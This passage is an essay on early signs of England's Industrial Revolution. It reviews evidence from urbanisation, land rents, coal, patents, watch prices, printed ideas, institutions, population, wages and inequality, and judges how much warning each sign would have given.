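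The urban share of England's population grew from around 5 percent in 1550 to between 20 and 30 percent in 1750, depending on how large a place has to be to count as a town. The rise was fairly steady, so it has no clear turning point. But it began well before the Industrial Revolution, and Wrigley notes that towns hardly grew in most of continental Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

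Town growth shows only part of England's move out of farming. Wallis and colleagues calculate that about a quarter of rural men already worked in industry or services in the 1530s, and over 40 percent did by the 1720s. Many spun, wove or made metal goods in villages. An observer who ranked countries by the size of their towns would have thought an industrial revolution likelier in the Dutch Republic than in England.

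### What land rents reveal

If coal and industry were freeing the economy from its dependence on land, landowners should have received a smaller share of income. Bouscasse and colleagues used this idea to estimate how quickly land's importance fell. Their fuller model of the economy adds capital, K, to land and labour:

Y = A × Z^α × K^β × L^(1−α−β)

Tenants will pay rent up to the amount that extra land adds to output. With S as the rent on a unit of land, total rent is then

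S × Z = α × Y

so α is land's factor share. Suppose landlords receive 54 out of an output of 100. If output quadruples on the same land and α stays the same, rents must quadruple too. If rents only double, landlords receive 108 out of 400, and α has fallen from 0.54 to 0.27.

This is close to what Bouscasse and colleagues found. After 1760, England's workforce and capital stock grew very quickly, but land rents rose only modestly. If land had mattered as much as before, this growth should have pushed rents up sharply. By comparing rents with wages, population and capital, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's share (α) fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 in 1860, while capital's share rose from 0.23 to 0.35 and labour's from 0.23 to 0.36.

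The change weakened the Malthusian link between population and wages. In the model, once capital has adjusted, a 1 percent increase in workers lowers wages by α/(1 − β) percent. Doubling the workforce would have reduced wages by about 38 percent with the earlier shares but by 27 percent with the 1860 shares. Steinsson concludes that growth was rapid after 1760 largely because land scarcity eased. That explains why productivity growth speeds up much less in the fuller model than in one where land's share stays fixed.

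The model holds land's share constant until 1760, so it can't show whether the share had begun to fall earlier, as the spread of coal might suggest. The estimate of 0.54 also depends on how easily labour can replace land. In the version without capital, the estimated slope of 0.70 implies a land share of about 0.46 if substitution is harder than the standard formula assumes.

Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the steam engine. That seems doubtful for the first few decades, because engines burned so little coal before 1800. The growth of industry, coal burned for heat and perhaps imported food probably also helped to hold down rents.

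### Whether coal caused growth or responded to it

The economic historians Clark and Jacks argue in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869* that coal output rose because the rest of the economy was growing. Annual output from the northeastern coalfields increased twelvefold between the 1740s and the 1860s, while the real price at the mine rose only moderately. Better technology may have offset the rising cost of digging deeper, or there may have been plenty of coal that miners could extract at little extra cost. Prices and output alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

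To test whether landowners expected coal to become much more valuable, Clark and Jacks looked at the rents that mine operators paid them. If deeper coal was going to be much more expensive to mine, an owner of shallow coal should have left it in the ground until prices rose, unless someone offered a high rent. In their simulation of sharply rising costs, rents in the 1740s were about 42 percent of the price of coal at the mine. In more than 200 actual leases, rents averaged about 10 percent. A group of mine operators also paid some owners not to mine, and for one colliery it paid £300 a year from 1734 to 1776. Owners who expected their coal to become much more valuable would have left it in the ground without being paid.

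They conclude that coal output could have expanded at any time before 1760 if demand had been high enough. Demand then rose with population, incomes and better iron smelting, while cheaper shipping and lower taxes nearly halved the real price of coal in London. Productivity in coal mining grew by only about 0.1 percent a year, compared with 3.1 percent in cotton textiles. Without the productivity growth in mining, national output in the 1860s would have been just 0.2 percent lower.

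This is good evidence that progress in mining did not drive the Industrial Revolution, but weaker evidence that the country could have managed without coal. Clark and Jacks estimate that replacing the coal burned in English homes in the 1860s with firewood would have taken 25 million acres, nearly all of England's farmland. They suggest that the wood could have come from the Baltic instead, at an extra cost of at most 2 percent of GDP. Replacing industrial coal would have cost at least another 4 percent, although they expect iron-making and similar industries would have moved abroad. They admit this part of the argument is speculative. Their estimates also use the historical costs of shipping wood, which might have risen steeply at many times the volume. A modest share of GDP can also understate the importance of an input that is hard to replace.

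*Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* provides evidence that coal did matter later. It compares the populations of European cities at different distances from coal, before and after coal-powered technologies became available. Growing cities might have encouraged people to look for coal nearby, so the analysis uses distance to rocks from the Carboniferous era, which often contain coal and whose location no city could affect. Access to coal had a strong effect on city size from 1800 onward.

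The two findings are compatible if coal's role changed. Before 1800, coal use probably spread mostly because towns and industry were growing, although cheap heating also helped the textile trades near the coalfields. But a large coal industry may have been a precondition for the steam engine. The first engines burned so much fuel that they were profitable only at coal mines, where fuel was almost free and there was water to pump out.

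## Invention, ideas and institutions before the Industrial Revolution

The steam engine let people use coal to produce motion as well as heat, so a count of inventions might have given better warning of the Industrial Revolution than the amount of coal burned. Patent records provide such a count, though a poor one. Historians have also looked for signs in printed books and in the political settlement that followed the Glorious Revolution of 1688.

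### What patents count

Under a law of 1624, an English patent gave its holder the sole right to use or sell an invention for a limited time. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn about patents and innovation from the past?* reports about seven grants a year until the 1750s and 500 a year by the 1840s. Over those 90 years, annual grants doubled about every 15 years, the same pace as the scientific journals that Hanson traces from about 1750.

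According to *Inventive Activities, Patents and Early Industrialisation* (MacLeod and Nuvolari, 2016), the economic historian Richard Sullivan dated the acceleration in patenting to 1757. When he later looked at separate industries in *The Revolution of Ideas* (Sullivan, 1990), he found that patenting sped up soon after 1760 in those known for new technology, but that many others were inventive too. He concluded that there was probably no leading sector and that the causes may have been economy-wide. If so, a forecaster would have gained little by watching one industry's patents instead of the total.

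Patents were expensive. One for England and Wales cost about £100, when a skilled worker earned £1 or £2 a week, and extending it to Scotland and Ireland cost another £200 to £250. A reform in 1852 cut the fee for the whole United Kingdom from about £350 to £25, and the number of patents rose from 455 in 1851 to 2,187 in 1853. That rise clearly reflects the reform rather than an almost fivefold increase in inventiveness. But fees and patent law changed little between 1700 and 1849, so a cut in price can't explain the break in 1757.

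Many inventors never sought a patent. Of the nearly 14,000 innovations at the Great Exhibition of 1851, only 12 percent had one. Machine makers, miners, metalworkers and chemists patented little in the eighteenth century, and *Secrets for Sale?* finds that patenting was not widespread in the Staffordshire potteries either. Other people took out patents for reasons that had little to do with invention, such as advertising a medicine or impressing friends. *Success and failure in England's patent system* examines 722 unsuccessful applications from 1783 to 1834 and finds that more novel applications were more likely to fail. Patent counts may therefore miss some of the inventions of most interest to a forecaster.

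Patents may also have followed growth instead of preceding it. MacLeod and Nuvolari describe a statistical study by Greasley and Oxley, who found that between 1780 and 1851 changes in cotton, iron and mining output mostly came before changes in patenting. One explanation is that a patent is worth more in a growing market. The study's data start more than twenty years after the break, so they can't show what caused it.

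An earlier break shows how much a change in the rules can affect patenting. From 1734, patentees routinely had to supply a technical description, or specification, of their invention. Cox (2020), in *Patent disclosure and England's early industrial revolution*, found that patents per head rose abruptly that year, but only in London, where officials stored the specifications. A nationwide surge in inventiveness should have raised patenting elsewhere too. Cox argues that patenting rose in London because people there could now learn from others' inventions. He also found that London inventors began to respond to patents from outside the city in 1734.

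That explanation is plausible but uncertain. Many specifications were vague, and officials kept them in several offices without an effective catalogue. There were also only about seven patents a year in the country, so a few busy inventors could have changed the London figures considerably.

### Major inventions came at random

A patent count gives the same weight to a steam engine and a candle-wick. Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2020), in *Patterns of Innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, tried to correct this by scoring the quality of all 13,070 English patents from 1700 to 1850. They combined three measures:

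- how often engineering and legal publications mentioned the patent, according to an index that the Patent Office official Bennet Woodcroft compiled in the nineteenth century
- how many of ten modern reference works on the history of technology mention it
- how many of nine biographical dictionaries and similar sources mention the inventor

For each measure, they removed the average differences between decades and between industries. They then estimated the common factor behind what remained and used it to rank the patents. James Watt's separate condenser, which greatly reduced the fuel a steam engine burned, ranked first. They classed the top 0.5 percent, about 65 patents, as "macroinventions", a term the economic historian Joel Mokyr coined for radically new ideas without a clear precedent. The rest were "microinventions", which improve or adapt existing techniques.

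To find out whether major inventions came in bursts, Nuvolari and colleagues compared two statistical models of the number per year. In a Poisson process, inventions arrive independently of one another, and the variance of the yearly count equals its mean, μ. In the alternative, a negative binomial process,

variance = μ(1 + αμ)

so any α above zero means that good and bad years differ by more than chance would produce. With 65 inventions in 151 years, μ is about 0.43. The variance would also be 0.43 if the inventions were independent, but about 0.62 if α were 1.

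The major inventions fit the Poisson process, while the minor ones clustered. The number of minor inventions also tended to grow faster in years when the economy did, especially after 1800. Nuvolari and colleagues conclude that chance played a large part in major inventions. If they are right, a forecaster could not have taken a run of breakthroughs as a sign that more would soon follow.

This result seems hard to reconcile with another that Nuvolari and colleagues report, that most major inventions fell between 1750 and 1800, a third of the period. At a constant rate, about 22 of the 65 should have come in those years, and the chance of more than half doing so is below 1 percent. The two findings are compatible if the rate rose and fell slowly over the century, because the test detects short bursts better than gradual changes. Removing the differences between decades might also have hidden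 some clustering, but the list of top patents hardly changes without that step.

Over half of the major inventions had appeared by 1800, but only 16 percent of the minor ones had. Many historians think productivity growth didn't speed up until the early nineteenth century because the major inventions first needed decades of small improvements. On that view, major inventions were an early sign of faster growth, appearing perhaps several decades before it.

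Few people could have identified the important inventions at the time. Woodcroft's index contains few references to John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733, which later became famous in weaving. It contains more to a steamboat that Jonathan Hulls patented in 1736 and that nobody is known to have tried. The quality index ranks the shuttle far higher because modern historians do.

### Engineers and watches

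Patentees' occupations are easier to observe than the quality of their ideas. Hanlon (2022), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, linked patents from 1700 to 1849 to some 8,300 inventors and grouped the inventors by their stated occupation. Engineers were almost absent before 1760. They accounted for about 10 percent of patents in the first decade of the nineteenth century and 20 percent in the 1840s. They also produced more patents each than other inventors, and their patents were of higher quality and covered a wider range of technologies.

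Hanlon followed individuals through their careers to test whether craftsmen who began calling themselves engineers had changed more than their title. Joseph Bramah, for example, who became famous for his locks and his hydraulic press, appears in the records as a cabinet maker in 1778, an engine maker in 1785 and an engineer from 1795. Hanlon found that people patented more and worked with more co-inventors once they called themselves engineers. Success might have led people to adopt the title, so this doesn't prove that the profession made them more inventive. But the people in charge of large building projects also became more professional. Before 1750, most had little relevant training or experience, whereas later ones increasingly ran established firms and trained their successors.

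Hanlon found no comparable rise of engineers in French patents between 1791 and 1843. The rise of engineers is therefore a more distinctive sign of British industrialisation than invention in general, but hardly an early one. The few engineers in the patent rolls of the 1760s would have been easy to overlook, and by the time engineers held a tenth of patents, the Industrial Revolution was well under way.

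Prices can reveal invention that patents miss. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith estimated that a watch movement that had cost £20 in the middle of the seventeenth century might cost £1 in his own day. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2015) checked this in *Adam Smith, Watch Prices, and the Industrial Revolution*, using more than 3,200 watches in the records of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, where theft victims stated the value of what they had lost. After adjusting for inflation, they found that the prices of silver and gold watches both fell by 1.3 percent a year from 1710 to 1809. The price of a silver watch fell from about £6 to about £2.

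Most of the cost of a silver watch was labour, and real wages were roughly constant, so the price fell mainly because each watch took less work to make. Output per worker in watchmaking must therefore have grown by about 1.3 percent a year. Estimates for British industry as a whole in the second half of the eighteenth century range from about 0.3 to 0.6 percent a year. Assuming a modest improvement in quality, Kelly and Ó Gráda put the real fall in price at 2 percent a year, or 87 percent over a century, not far from Smith's 95 percent.

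Victims may have misjudged what their watches were worth, but random mistakes would not create a steady trend. A more likely bias is that people stopped prosecuting thefts of the cheapest watches as prices fell, which would mean the true decline was steeper than the recorded one. Only 92 of the records come from before 1710, which is the main weakness for dating the decline. Kelly and Ó Gráda think sustained progress went back at least to the late seventeenth century, soon after the balance spring made portable watches reasonably accurate. Their price series can't show when the decline started, because prices were already falling when the usable data begin.

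Watchmaking was the kind of sign Hanson recommends looking for, a small part of the old economy that was already improving unusually fast. It may also have helped other industries improve, since clock and watch makers helped design and build early textile machinery. But a forecaster who correctly spotted the progress in watches could still have picked the wrong industry. Watchmaking relied on hand tools and a fine division of labour rather than the powered machines of the Industrial Revolution, and by the 1820s it was struggling against cheap imports from the Continent.

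### Ideas in print

Mokyr argues that the Industrial Revolution depended on a change in beliefs. Educated Europeans came to think that understanding nature could improve human life, and in Britain this idea reached the craftsmen who could put it to use. His evidence comes mainly from the writings of prominent thinkers. *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same change in 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900.

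Almelhem and colleagues explain the method in a 2024 draft. They reduced each work to a count of how often each word occurred. They then used an algorithm called Latent Dirichlet Allocation to find 60 topics, or groups of words that tend to appear in the same works. One topic includes water, iron, engine, pressure and steam. They combined the topics that most often occurred together into three categories, which they labelled science, religion and political economy, and measured how far each work used the language of each. A single work, such as a sermon or a novel, could therefore score in two or all three categories.

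Each work also received a progress score, based on words that dictionaries and thesauruses associate with progress, and an industrial score, based on words from the indexes of a machinery handbook published between 1877 and 1903.

In the published version, the languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century, not the late seventeenth as in the draft. Works that combined the languages of science and political economy became more oriented towards progress during the Enlightenment. Works with more industrial language did so from the eighteenth century, particularly if they also combined science with political economy. In the draft, purely scientific writing was roughly neutral about progress. This pattern fits Mokyr's account fairly well, since he expected the change where science met practical affairs.

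The study gives stronger evidence that the language changed than of the decade in which it changed. Few works survive from the early years, and the draft grouped works into twenty-year windows, which blurs any turning point. The industrial vocabulary was also chosen with hindsight, so an author in 1700 could score highly only by using words that mattered to engineers nearly two centuries later. Printed language might also have followed economic change. As trade and manufacturing grew, more people may have wanted to read about improving them.

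In *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, Koschnick (2025) tested a more specific part of Mokyr's theory. Propositional knowledge is about how the world works, as in astronomy or chemistry, while prescriptive knowledge is about how to do things, as in navigation or machine design. Mokyr thinks earlier waves of invention faded because neither kind of knowledge did much to advance the other. He thinks each began to make the other more productive in the eighteenth century, so invention could continue.

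Koschnick used about 300,000 book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles then worked as short summaries, averaging 55 words. With a language model trained on historical text, he compared each title with earlier and later ones to estimate how innovative it was and how much it drew on the other kind of knowledge. The quantity of interest is

β = percentage change in innovativeness / percentage change in spillovers received

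where spillovers are the ideas a title takes from the other kind of knowledge. If β is 0.2, titles that drew 10 percent more on the other kind were 2 percent more innovative. Mokyr's theory predicts that β should be zero or negative at first and later become positive in both directions.

That is roughly what Koschnick found. The relationship was neutral or negative in the early seventeenth century, weakened over the next 140 years and became positive around 1740. Fourteen presumably unrelated fields, including poetry and drama, showed no such pattern. Rewriting every title in a simpler style made little difference to the results, so changes in prose style are unlikely to explain them.

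The result is only an association, since inventive authors may have read more widely without the reading making their work inventive. If it holds up, it is one of the more promising signs from the period, because it bears on whether a wave of invention is likely to last, not just on how large it is.

### The settlement of 1688

The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast offered the most influential institutional explanation in 1989, arguing that the settlement after the Glorious Revolution made property and credit secure by limiting what the Crown could do. Earlier kings had imposed forced loans and sold monopolies, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying more than £1 million he owed to bankers. After 1688, the Crown could not tax without Parliament, where lenders and property owners had strong influence. If this made repayment more certain, the government should have been able to borrow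 more and at lower rates.

The English government borrowed much more after the revolution of 1688, and its debt rose from about £1 million that year to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 8 percent in 1694, when the new Bank of England made its first loan to the state, and to about 3 percent in the 1730s. But 14 percent was a wartime rate, and Charles II had mostly paid between 6 and 10 percent. Borrowing therefore became more expensive at first, and took decades to become much cheaper than it had been before the revolution.

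The economists Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that British government borrowing stayed costly and volatile for about forty years after 1688. Interest rates rose in wartime and moved with those in the Netherlands, which suggests that international conditions mattered at least as much as English politics. The settlement probably helped the state raise money eventually, but for a generation the interest on government debt would have been hard to interpret as an early sign of economic change.

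Private interest rates provide a better test of whether property became more secure. Suppose a field brings in £5 a year in rent. A buyer who expects to keep it might pay £100, a return of 5 percent. A buyer who fears losing it might pay only £70, a return of about 7 percent. If ownership became safer after 1688, returns on land should have fallen. Gregory Clark used the prices and rents of English land to look for such a fall and found no break around that date. He concluded that private property had been secure since at least 1600.

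Legal limits on interest rates suggest a similar pattern. Parliament lowered the limit from 10 to 8 percent in 1624, to 6 percent in 1651 and to 5 percent in 1714, so most of the reduction came before the Glorious Revolution. These limits are only a rough guide to market rates, since lenders could evade them. Defenders of North and Weingast could also argue that heavy war borrowing after 1688 pushed private rates up while more secure property rights pulled them down. That might explain a delayed fall in rates, but it isn't positive evidence of a break.

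Another objection is that productivity growth seems to have begun around 1600, nearly 90 years before the settlement of 1688. Bouscasse and colleagues take this as support for the view, associated with Marx, that economic change drove political change rather than the reverse. Their date is uncertain, with roughly a one-in-four chance that growth began after 1680. If growth did begin before the settlement, the settlement couldn't have been the original cause, though it could have helped to sustain growth.

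### Older institutions and the problem of dating them

One could reply that North and Weingast chose the wrong institutions, since common law, secure titles to land, the decline of serfdom and a Parliament with some power over taxation all dated from well before 1688. Clark's finding that property was already secure in 1600 is compatible with this. But if these institutions were preconditions for growth, they are of little use for predicting when it would begin.

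The date given to English patent law depends on which step one counts. Parliament passed the statute in 1624, specifications became standard in 1734, and in 1778 Lord Mansfield ruled that they had to be clear enough for another skilled person to use the invention. North and Robert Thomas wrote that by 1700 England had begun to protect property in knowledge and that the stage was set for the Industrial Revolution. Scholars who stress the law attribute the 133 years between the statute and Sullivan's break in 1757 to the time courts needed to establish patentees' rights. They may be right, but an explanation that allows any delay fits almost any history. Switzerland also industrialised without a patent system, so patents can't have been necessary everywhere.

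France provides another check on explanations that depend on English institutions. It granted separate patents for new inventions and for ideas brought from abroad, mostly from Britain. Hallmann, Rosenberger and Yavuz (2021), in *Invention and Technological Leadership during the Industrial Revolution*, found that industries with many French inventions also had many imported ones, with a correlation of 0.83. They regard this as consistent with invention speeding up in both countries at once. But imported patents measure British invention only indirectly, because firms in a booming French industry might have wanted more ideas from every source, whatever was happening in Britain. The data also begin in 1791, too late to show which country accelerated first.

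An institutional sign is testable only if someone specifies what it should change, where and how soon. The settlement of 1688 partly meets this standard because it has a clear date and implies lower interest rates, but rates mostly did not change as predicted. Cox's rule of 1734 does better because patenting changed in the expected year and city. Secure property in general can't be tested this way because it has no agreed starting date, and researchers can choose from several centuries of English law after they know when growth began.

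### How far ahead each sign changed

None of the dated signs in this table came before 1600. Their lead times are therefore useful only for the later reference dates.

| Sign | When it changed | Years before 1760 | Years before 1810 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political settlement | 1688 | 72 | 122 | Little effect on private interest rates |
| Falling watch prices | By 1710 | At least 50 | At least 100 | One trade, which later declined |
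| More patents per head in London | 1734 | 26 | 76 | Followed a change in the rules |
| Theory and practice reinforce each other | About 1740 | 20 | 70 | An association in titles |
| Languages of science and religion separate | About 1750 | About 10 | About 60 | Imprecise date |
| Faster patenting nationwide | 1757 | 3 | 53 | May follow output |
| Engineers begin to appear among patentees | 1760s | None | 40 to 50 | Very few at first |

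Institutional change came earliest before the traditional start of the Industrial Revolution in 1760, if it is dated to the settlement of 1688, but we can have little confidence that the settlement signalled faster growth. The best-supported early sign is invention in watchmaking, which came at least 50 years before 1760. The national patent count changed at almost the same time as the Industrial Revolution began. Changes in ideas probably came no more than 20 years before it, and their dates are uncertain enough that they may not have come first at all.

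Every sign in the table appeared at least 40 years before 1810, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model that gives that date assumes it. Progress in watchmaking was visible in watch prices nearly half a century before patents rose across the country. That lead is more informative because it doesn't depend on any reference date.

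## Population growth, wages and inequality in industrialising England

England's population grew quickly in the sixteenth century, stalled for about eighty years after 1650 and then grew faster than ever before. Much of the first rise was a recovery from plague, and the fastest part of the second came after the Industrial Revolution had begun. Population was therefore a poor early sign by itself. Wages and inequality were no better, although wages are more informative when considered together with population.

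### Growth, a stall and faster growth

Britain had no census before 1801, so Wrigley and his co-authors estimated earlier population totals from parish registers. Oeppen (2024), in *What was the size of the English population before the first census*, describes their method. Volunteers counted baptisms, marriages and burials in 404 parishes, about 4 percent of the total. The researchers then adjusted for babies who died before baptism, religious dissenters and London, and gave large parishes less weight. They tested the method on Sweden, which has good records from 1751, and the estimates were satisfactorily close to the Swedish censuses. This test supports the method, but it can't show that English clergy kept equally complete registers.

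*Population Growth and Expansion of the Market* (Munro, 2012) reprints the 1997 version of the series. The figures below are for England without Wales, and the growth rates are calculated from them.

| Year | Population (millions) | Annual growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1551 | 3.07 | – |
| 1601 | 4.16 | 0.61% |
| 1651 | 5.31 | 0.49% |
| 1701 | 5.21 | −0.04% |
| 1751 | 5.92 | 0.26% |
| 1801 | 8.67 | 0.77% |
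| 1851 | 16.73 | 1.32% |

England's population had already been rising for decades by 1600, when productivity may have started to grow. But population had halved after 1300, and the recovery brought no gain in productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues assume that population peaked at between 4.5 and 6 million before the Black Death, so England may have had no more people in 1651 than three and a half centuries earlier.

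Population growth was a slightly better early sign of the Industrial Revolution, which is traditionally dated from 1760. Lasting growth resumed around 1731 and averaged 0.5 percent a year over the next three decades. But this pace was not unusual, since the population grew by 0.79 percent a year between 1561 and 1601, compared with 0.58 percent in the forty years centred on 1761. Growth became clearly exceptional only after 1800, when it stayed above 1.2 percent a year until the mid-1830s.

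Between 1680 and 1820, England's population grew by 133 percent, compared with 62 percent for western Europe as a whole, 39 percent for France and 8 percent for the Netherlands. But much of that lead came from growth after 1780. Spain did not industrialise early, yet its population grew by 64 percent over the same 140 years, as much as England's had between 1550 and 1680.

### Why population responded slowly

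Population growth could have been a cause of industrialisation, a consequence of it or both. According to Munro, Wrigley attributes about 70 percent of the growth to birth rates, which rose mainly because women married earlier and more of them married. Women's average age at first marriage fell from 26.3 in the 1710s to 25.0 in the 1750s and 23.1 in the 1830s.

In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, Wrigley (2010) explains why marriage depended on the economy. English couples normally set up their own household when they married, so they needed savings or help from their parents. A man and a woman working as farm servants might need ten years to save enough for a small farm. Better pay would have let couples marry sooner, which would make population growth partly a by-product of economic growth.

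The historian Peter Razzell disagrees, because he finds no significant change in the age of marriage before the late eighteenth century and thinks falling death rates drove the growth. If he is right, population could have risen for reasons that had little to do with the economy, and its growth would be an even less reliable sign. Earlier marriage and falling death rates probably both contributed. Deaths in childbirth, for example, fell from 16.3 per thousand births in the late seventeenth century to 5.8 in the early nineteenth.

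Even if incomes affected population, the effect was slow. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of income added only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade to population growth. The lower figure assumes that people always worked the same number of days a year, and its margin of error includes zero. With either figure, the population would have needed more than a century to make up half its losses from a plague. Short-term shocks could easily hide such a weak response. Between 1726 and 1731, the population fell by 3.4 percent, enough to cancel six to eleven years of the extra growth from a doubling of income.

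Bouscasse and colleagues nevertheless find that their model, given the population in 1740 and actual wages and days worked, can account for most of the rise in population from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Daily wages rose only modestly, but people worked more days, so their annual incomes rose much more. The model's fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because they estimated how strongly population growth responds to income from data that include those same years. It also relies on estimates of days worked that other historians dispute.

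A stall in population may have helped the English economy more than growth. Wrigley gives the example of a household that earns 100 units and spends 75 on necessities. If its income rises to 150, it might spend 100 on necessities and 50 on other goods, such as clocks, curtains and pottery, doubling its demand for them when its income has risen by only half. Slow population growth after 1650 could have kept workers scarce, which would have raised wages and so the demand for manufactured goods. The stall may therefore plausibly have contributed to industrialisation, but a forecaster would have had trouble distinguishing it from ordinary stagnation.

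### Reading wages and population together

Wrigley also compared population growth with changes in real wages over successive thirty-year periods from the mid-sixteenth century. Until the last quarter of the eighteenth century, wages tended to rise when the population grew by less than about 0.5 percent a year and to fall when it grew faster. Population growth then rose well above 1 percent a year, but wages edged up instead of collapsing.

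The threshold of 0.5 percent suggests that the economy was already growing slowly before the break. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, wages stay level if productivity growth equals population growth multiplied by land's share of income. With their share of 0.54, population growth of 5 percent a decade requires productivity growth of 2.7 percent a decade, which is close to the 2 percent they estimate for 1600 to 1800. Wrigley's later break is therefore consistent with their earlier one, because it marks when growth became fast enough to support a rapidly rising population.

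This break is a more specific sign than either series alone, but it came after 1760 and only a few decades before 1810, when productivity growth may have sped up. It would also have been slow to confirm. The estimate centred on 1781, for example, uses average wages from the 1790s, so even someone with perfect records would have had to wait about twenty years for it. Wrigley adds that wage data mostly cover men and assume continuous employment, although he thinks the change was large enough that it would still appear in better data.

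### Engels' pause

Wages lagged well behind output for part of the Industrial Revolution. Economic historians call this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Allen (2009) reports in *Engels' pause* that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

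| Period | Annual growth of output per worker | Annual growth of total factor productivity | Annual growth of the real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.19% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.69% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.94% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 0.89% | 1.61% |

On these figures, wages kept up with output until 1800, so the pause began about forty years after the traditional start of the Industrial Revolution. In the wage series that Bouscasse and colleagues use, wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, which would put the start of the pause thirty years before the traditional date. Because the choice of wage series can change the start date by seventy years, the pause is not much help in forecasting.

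The first explanation is population growth. In the model Bouscasse and colleagues use, the growing workforce lowered wages about as much as better methods raised them. Wages could therefore stay flat despite substantial progress, and a forecaster would need to know how fast the population was growing to detect that progress.

**The second explanation is that the gains went to the owners of capital.** Allen argues that new technology greatly increased the need for machines, buildings and towns, and that employers could not easily use extra workers in place of missing capital. He estimates an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of about 0.2, which means that if wages rose by 10 percent relative to the cost of capital, employers would use only about 2 percent more capital per worker. With an elasticity this low, even a modest shortage of capital would raise profits sharply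 relative to wages. Under a standard formula, if capital fell 10 percent behind the effective supply of labour, the ratio of profits to wages would rise by about half.

On Allen's figures, the return on capital rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the mid-nineteenth. Capital's share of income rose from 20 percent to over 40, while labour's fell from about 60 percent to 50. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits and workers saved almost nothing, so higher profits paid for more investment. By about 1850, the capital stock had caught up with the new technology, and wages began to rise with output.

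Allen tested this account by simulating the economy from 1770. He set the model to match the factor shares in 1770 and 1860, but it also reproduced the timing of the pause and its end, which he had not built in. When he removed productivity growth, neither output per worker nor inequality rose. When he removed population growth, the lag in wages almost disappeared.

The two explanations therefore partly agree. Allen accepts that the pause required population growth, but he doesn't think this was enough to cause it, because after 1860 the population grew about as fast as before and wages still rose with output. His account seems more complete, since it also explains why the pause ended. However, he calculates profits as whatever remains of national output after wages and rents, so any error in those estimates also affects his estimate of capital's share.

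Economists disagree about whether labour's share of income fell at all. In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) finds that it changed little. He distinguishes what wages could buy from what they cost employers relative to the price of the goods their workers made. Suppose a weaver's pay and the price of bread both rise by 10 percent while the price of cloth stays the same. The weaver can buy no more bread, but the employer must sell 10 percent more cloth to cover the weaver's pay. Workers' purchasing power can therefore stagnate without any income shifting to capital.

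Crafts also finds a much smaller gap between wage growth and output growth. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, reports figures from an earlier version of his paper: wages grew by 12 percent between 1770 and 1820, and output per worker by 16 percent. Those dates leave out the 1820s and 1830s, when Allen's figures still show wages lagging behind output, so the two comparisons are not equivalent. But Crafts's result makes a large fall in labour's share before 1820 less likely. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021), he suggests that slow wage growth may even have been a good outcome, given how fast the population was rising.

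If population growth was the main cause of the pause in wage growth, factor shares would have given little warning even with perfect data. If Allen is right, a rising profit rate and capital share would have been informative, but mostly between 1800 and 1840. They would have appeared at the same time as the faster growth around 1810, and after any earlier changes. They would also have been temporary, because investment eventually removed the capital shortage that caused them.

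### Inequality in the social tables

Factor shares don't measure inequality between individual incomes, since some labourers earned far more than others and some landowners were poor. The best evidence on incomes comes from social tables, in which writers of the time listed each social class with its number of families and their average income. Gregory King drew up a table for 1688, Joseph Massie for 1759 and Patrick Colquhoun for the first years of the nineteenth century.

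The economic historians Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson revised these tables in the 1980s. They estimated a Gini coefficient for income of between 0.45 and 0.5 in both 1688 and 1759, and slightly above 0.5 in the early 1800s. Coal use, work outside farming and probably productivity all grew in the seventy years before the Industrial Revolution, but inequality changed little in that time and rose more clearly afterwards.

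*Class structure and inequality during the industrial revolution* (Allen, 2019) extended their work on these tables and on two later ones, for 1846 and 1867. One change was to count servants separately from the rich households they lived in. Suppose a family of five has five servants and an income of £1,000. Treating them as one household gives £100 a head. If the servants receive £10 each, the family has £190 a head, so the original table understates inequality. Allen also estimated the earnings of women and children. His earlier working paper, *Revising England's Social Tables Once Again*, describes how he divided incomes into rents, profits and pay.

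These improvements can't fix the tables' main weakness, which is that the original compilers had no census and guessed many of the numbers. Later research on occupations has found the tables unreliable about how many people did each kind of work. The tables are also so far apart in time that a rise between 1759 and the early 1800s could have begun in 1760 or 1795, and there is no comparable table near 1600. On this evidence, inequality most likely rose during the Industrial Revolution rather than before it. The rise may not have lasted, since an essay reposted by the history website Brewminate puts the coefficient at 0.48 by about 1870, slightly lower than in the 1680s.

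### Inequality without industrialisation

Growth of any kind leaves more room for inequality. Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, used social tables to compare 28 pre-industrial societies with the highest inequality each could have sustained. If nearly everyone receives just enough to survive and a tiny elite takes the rest, the Gini coefficient is about

1 − s/m

where s is the income needed to survive and m is the average income. If the average is twice subsistence, the coefficient can't exceed 0.5, but if it is three times subsistence, the limit is 0.67. A rising coefficient may therefore mean only that a society has become rich enough to be more unequal.

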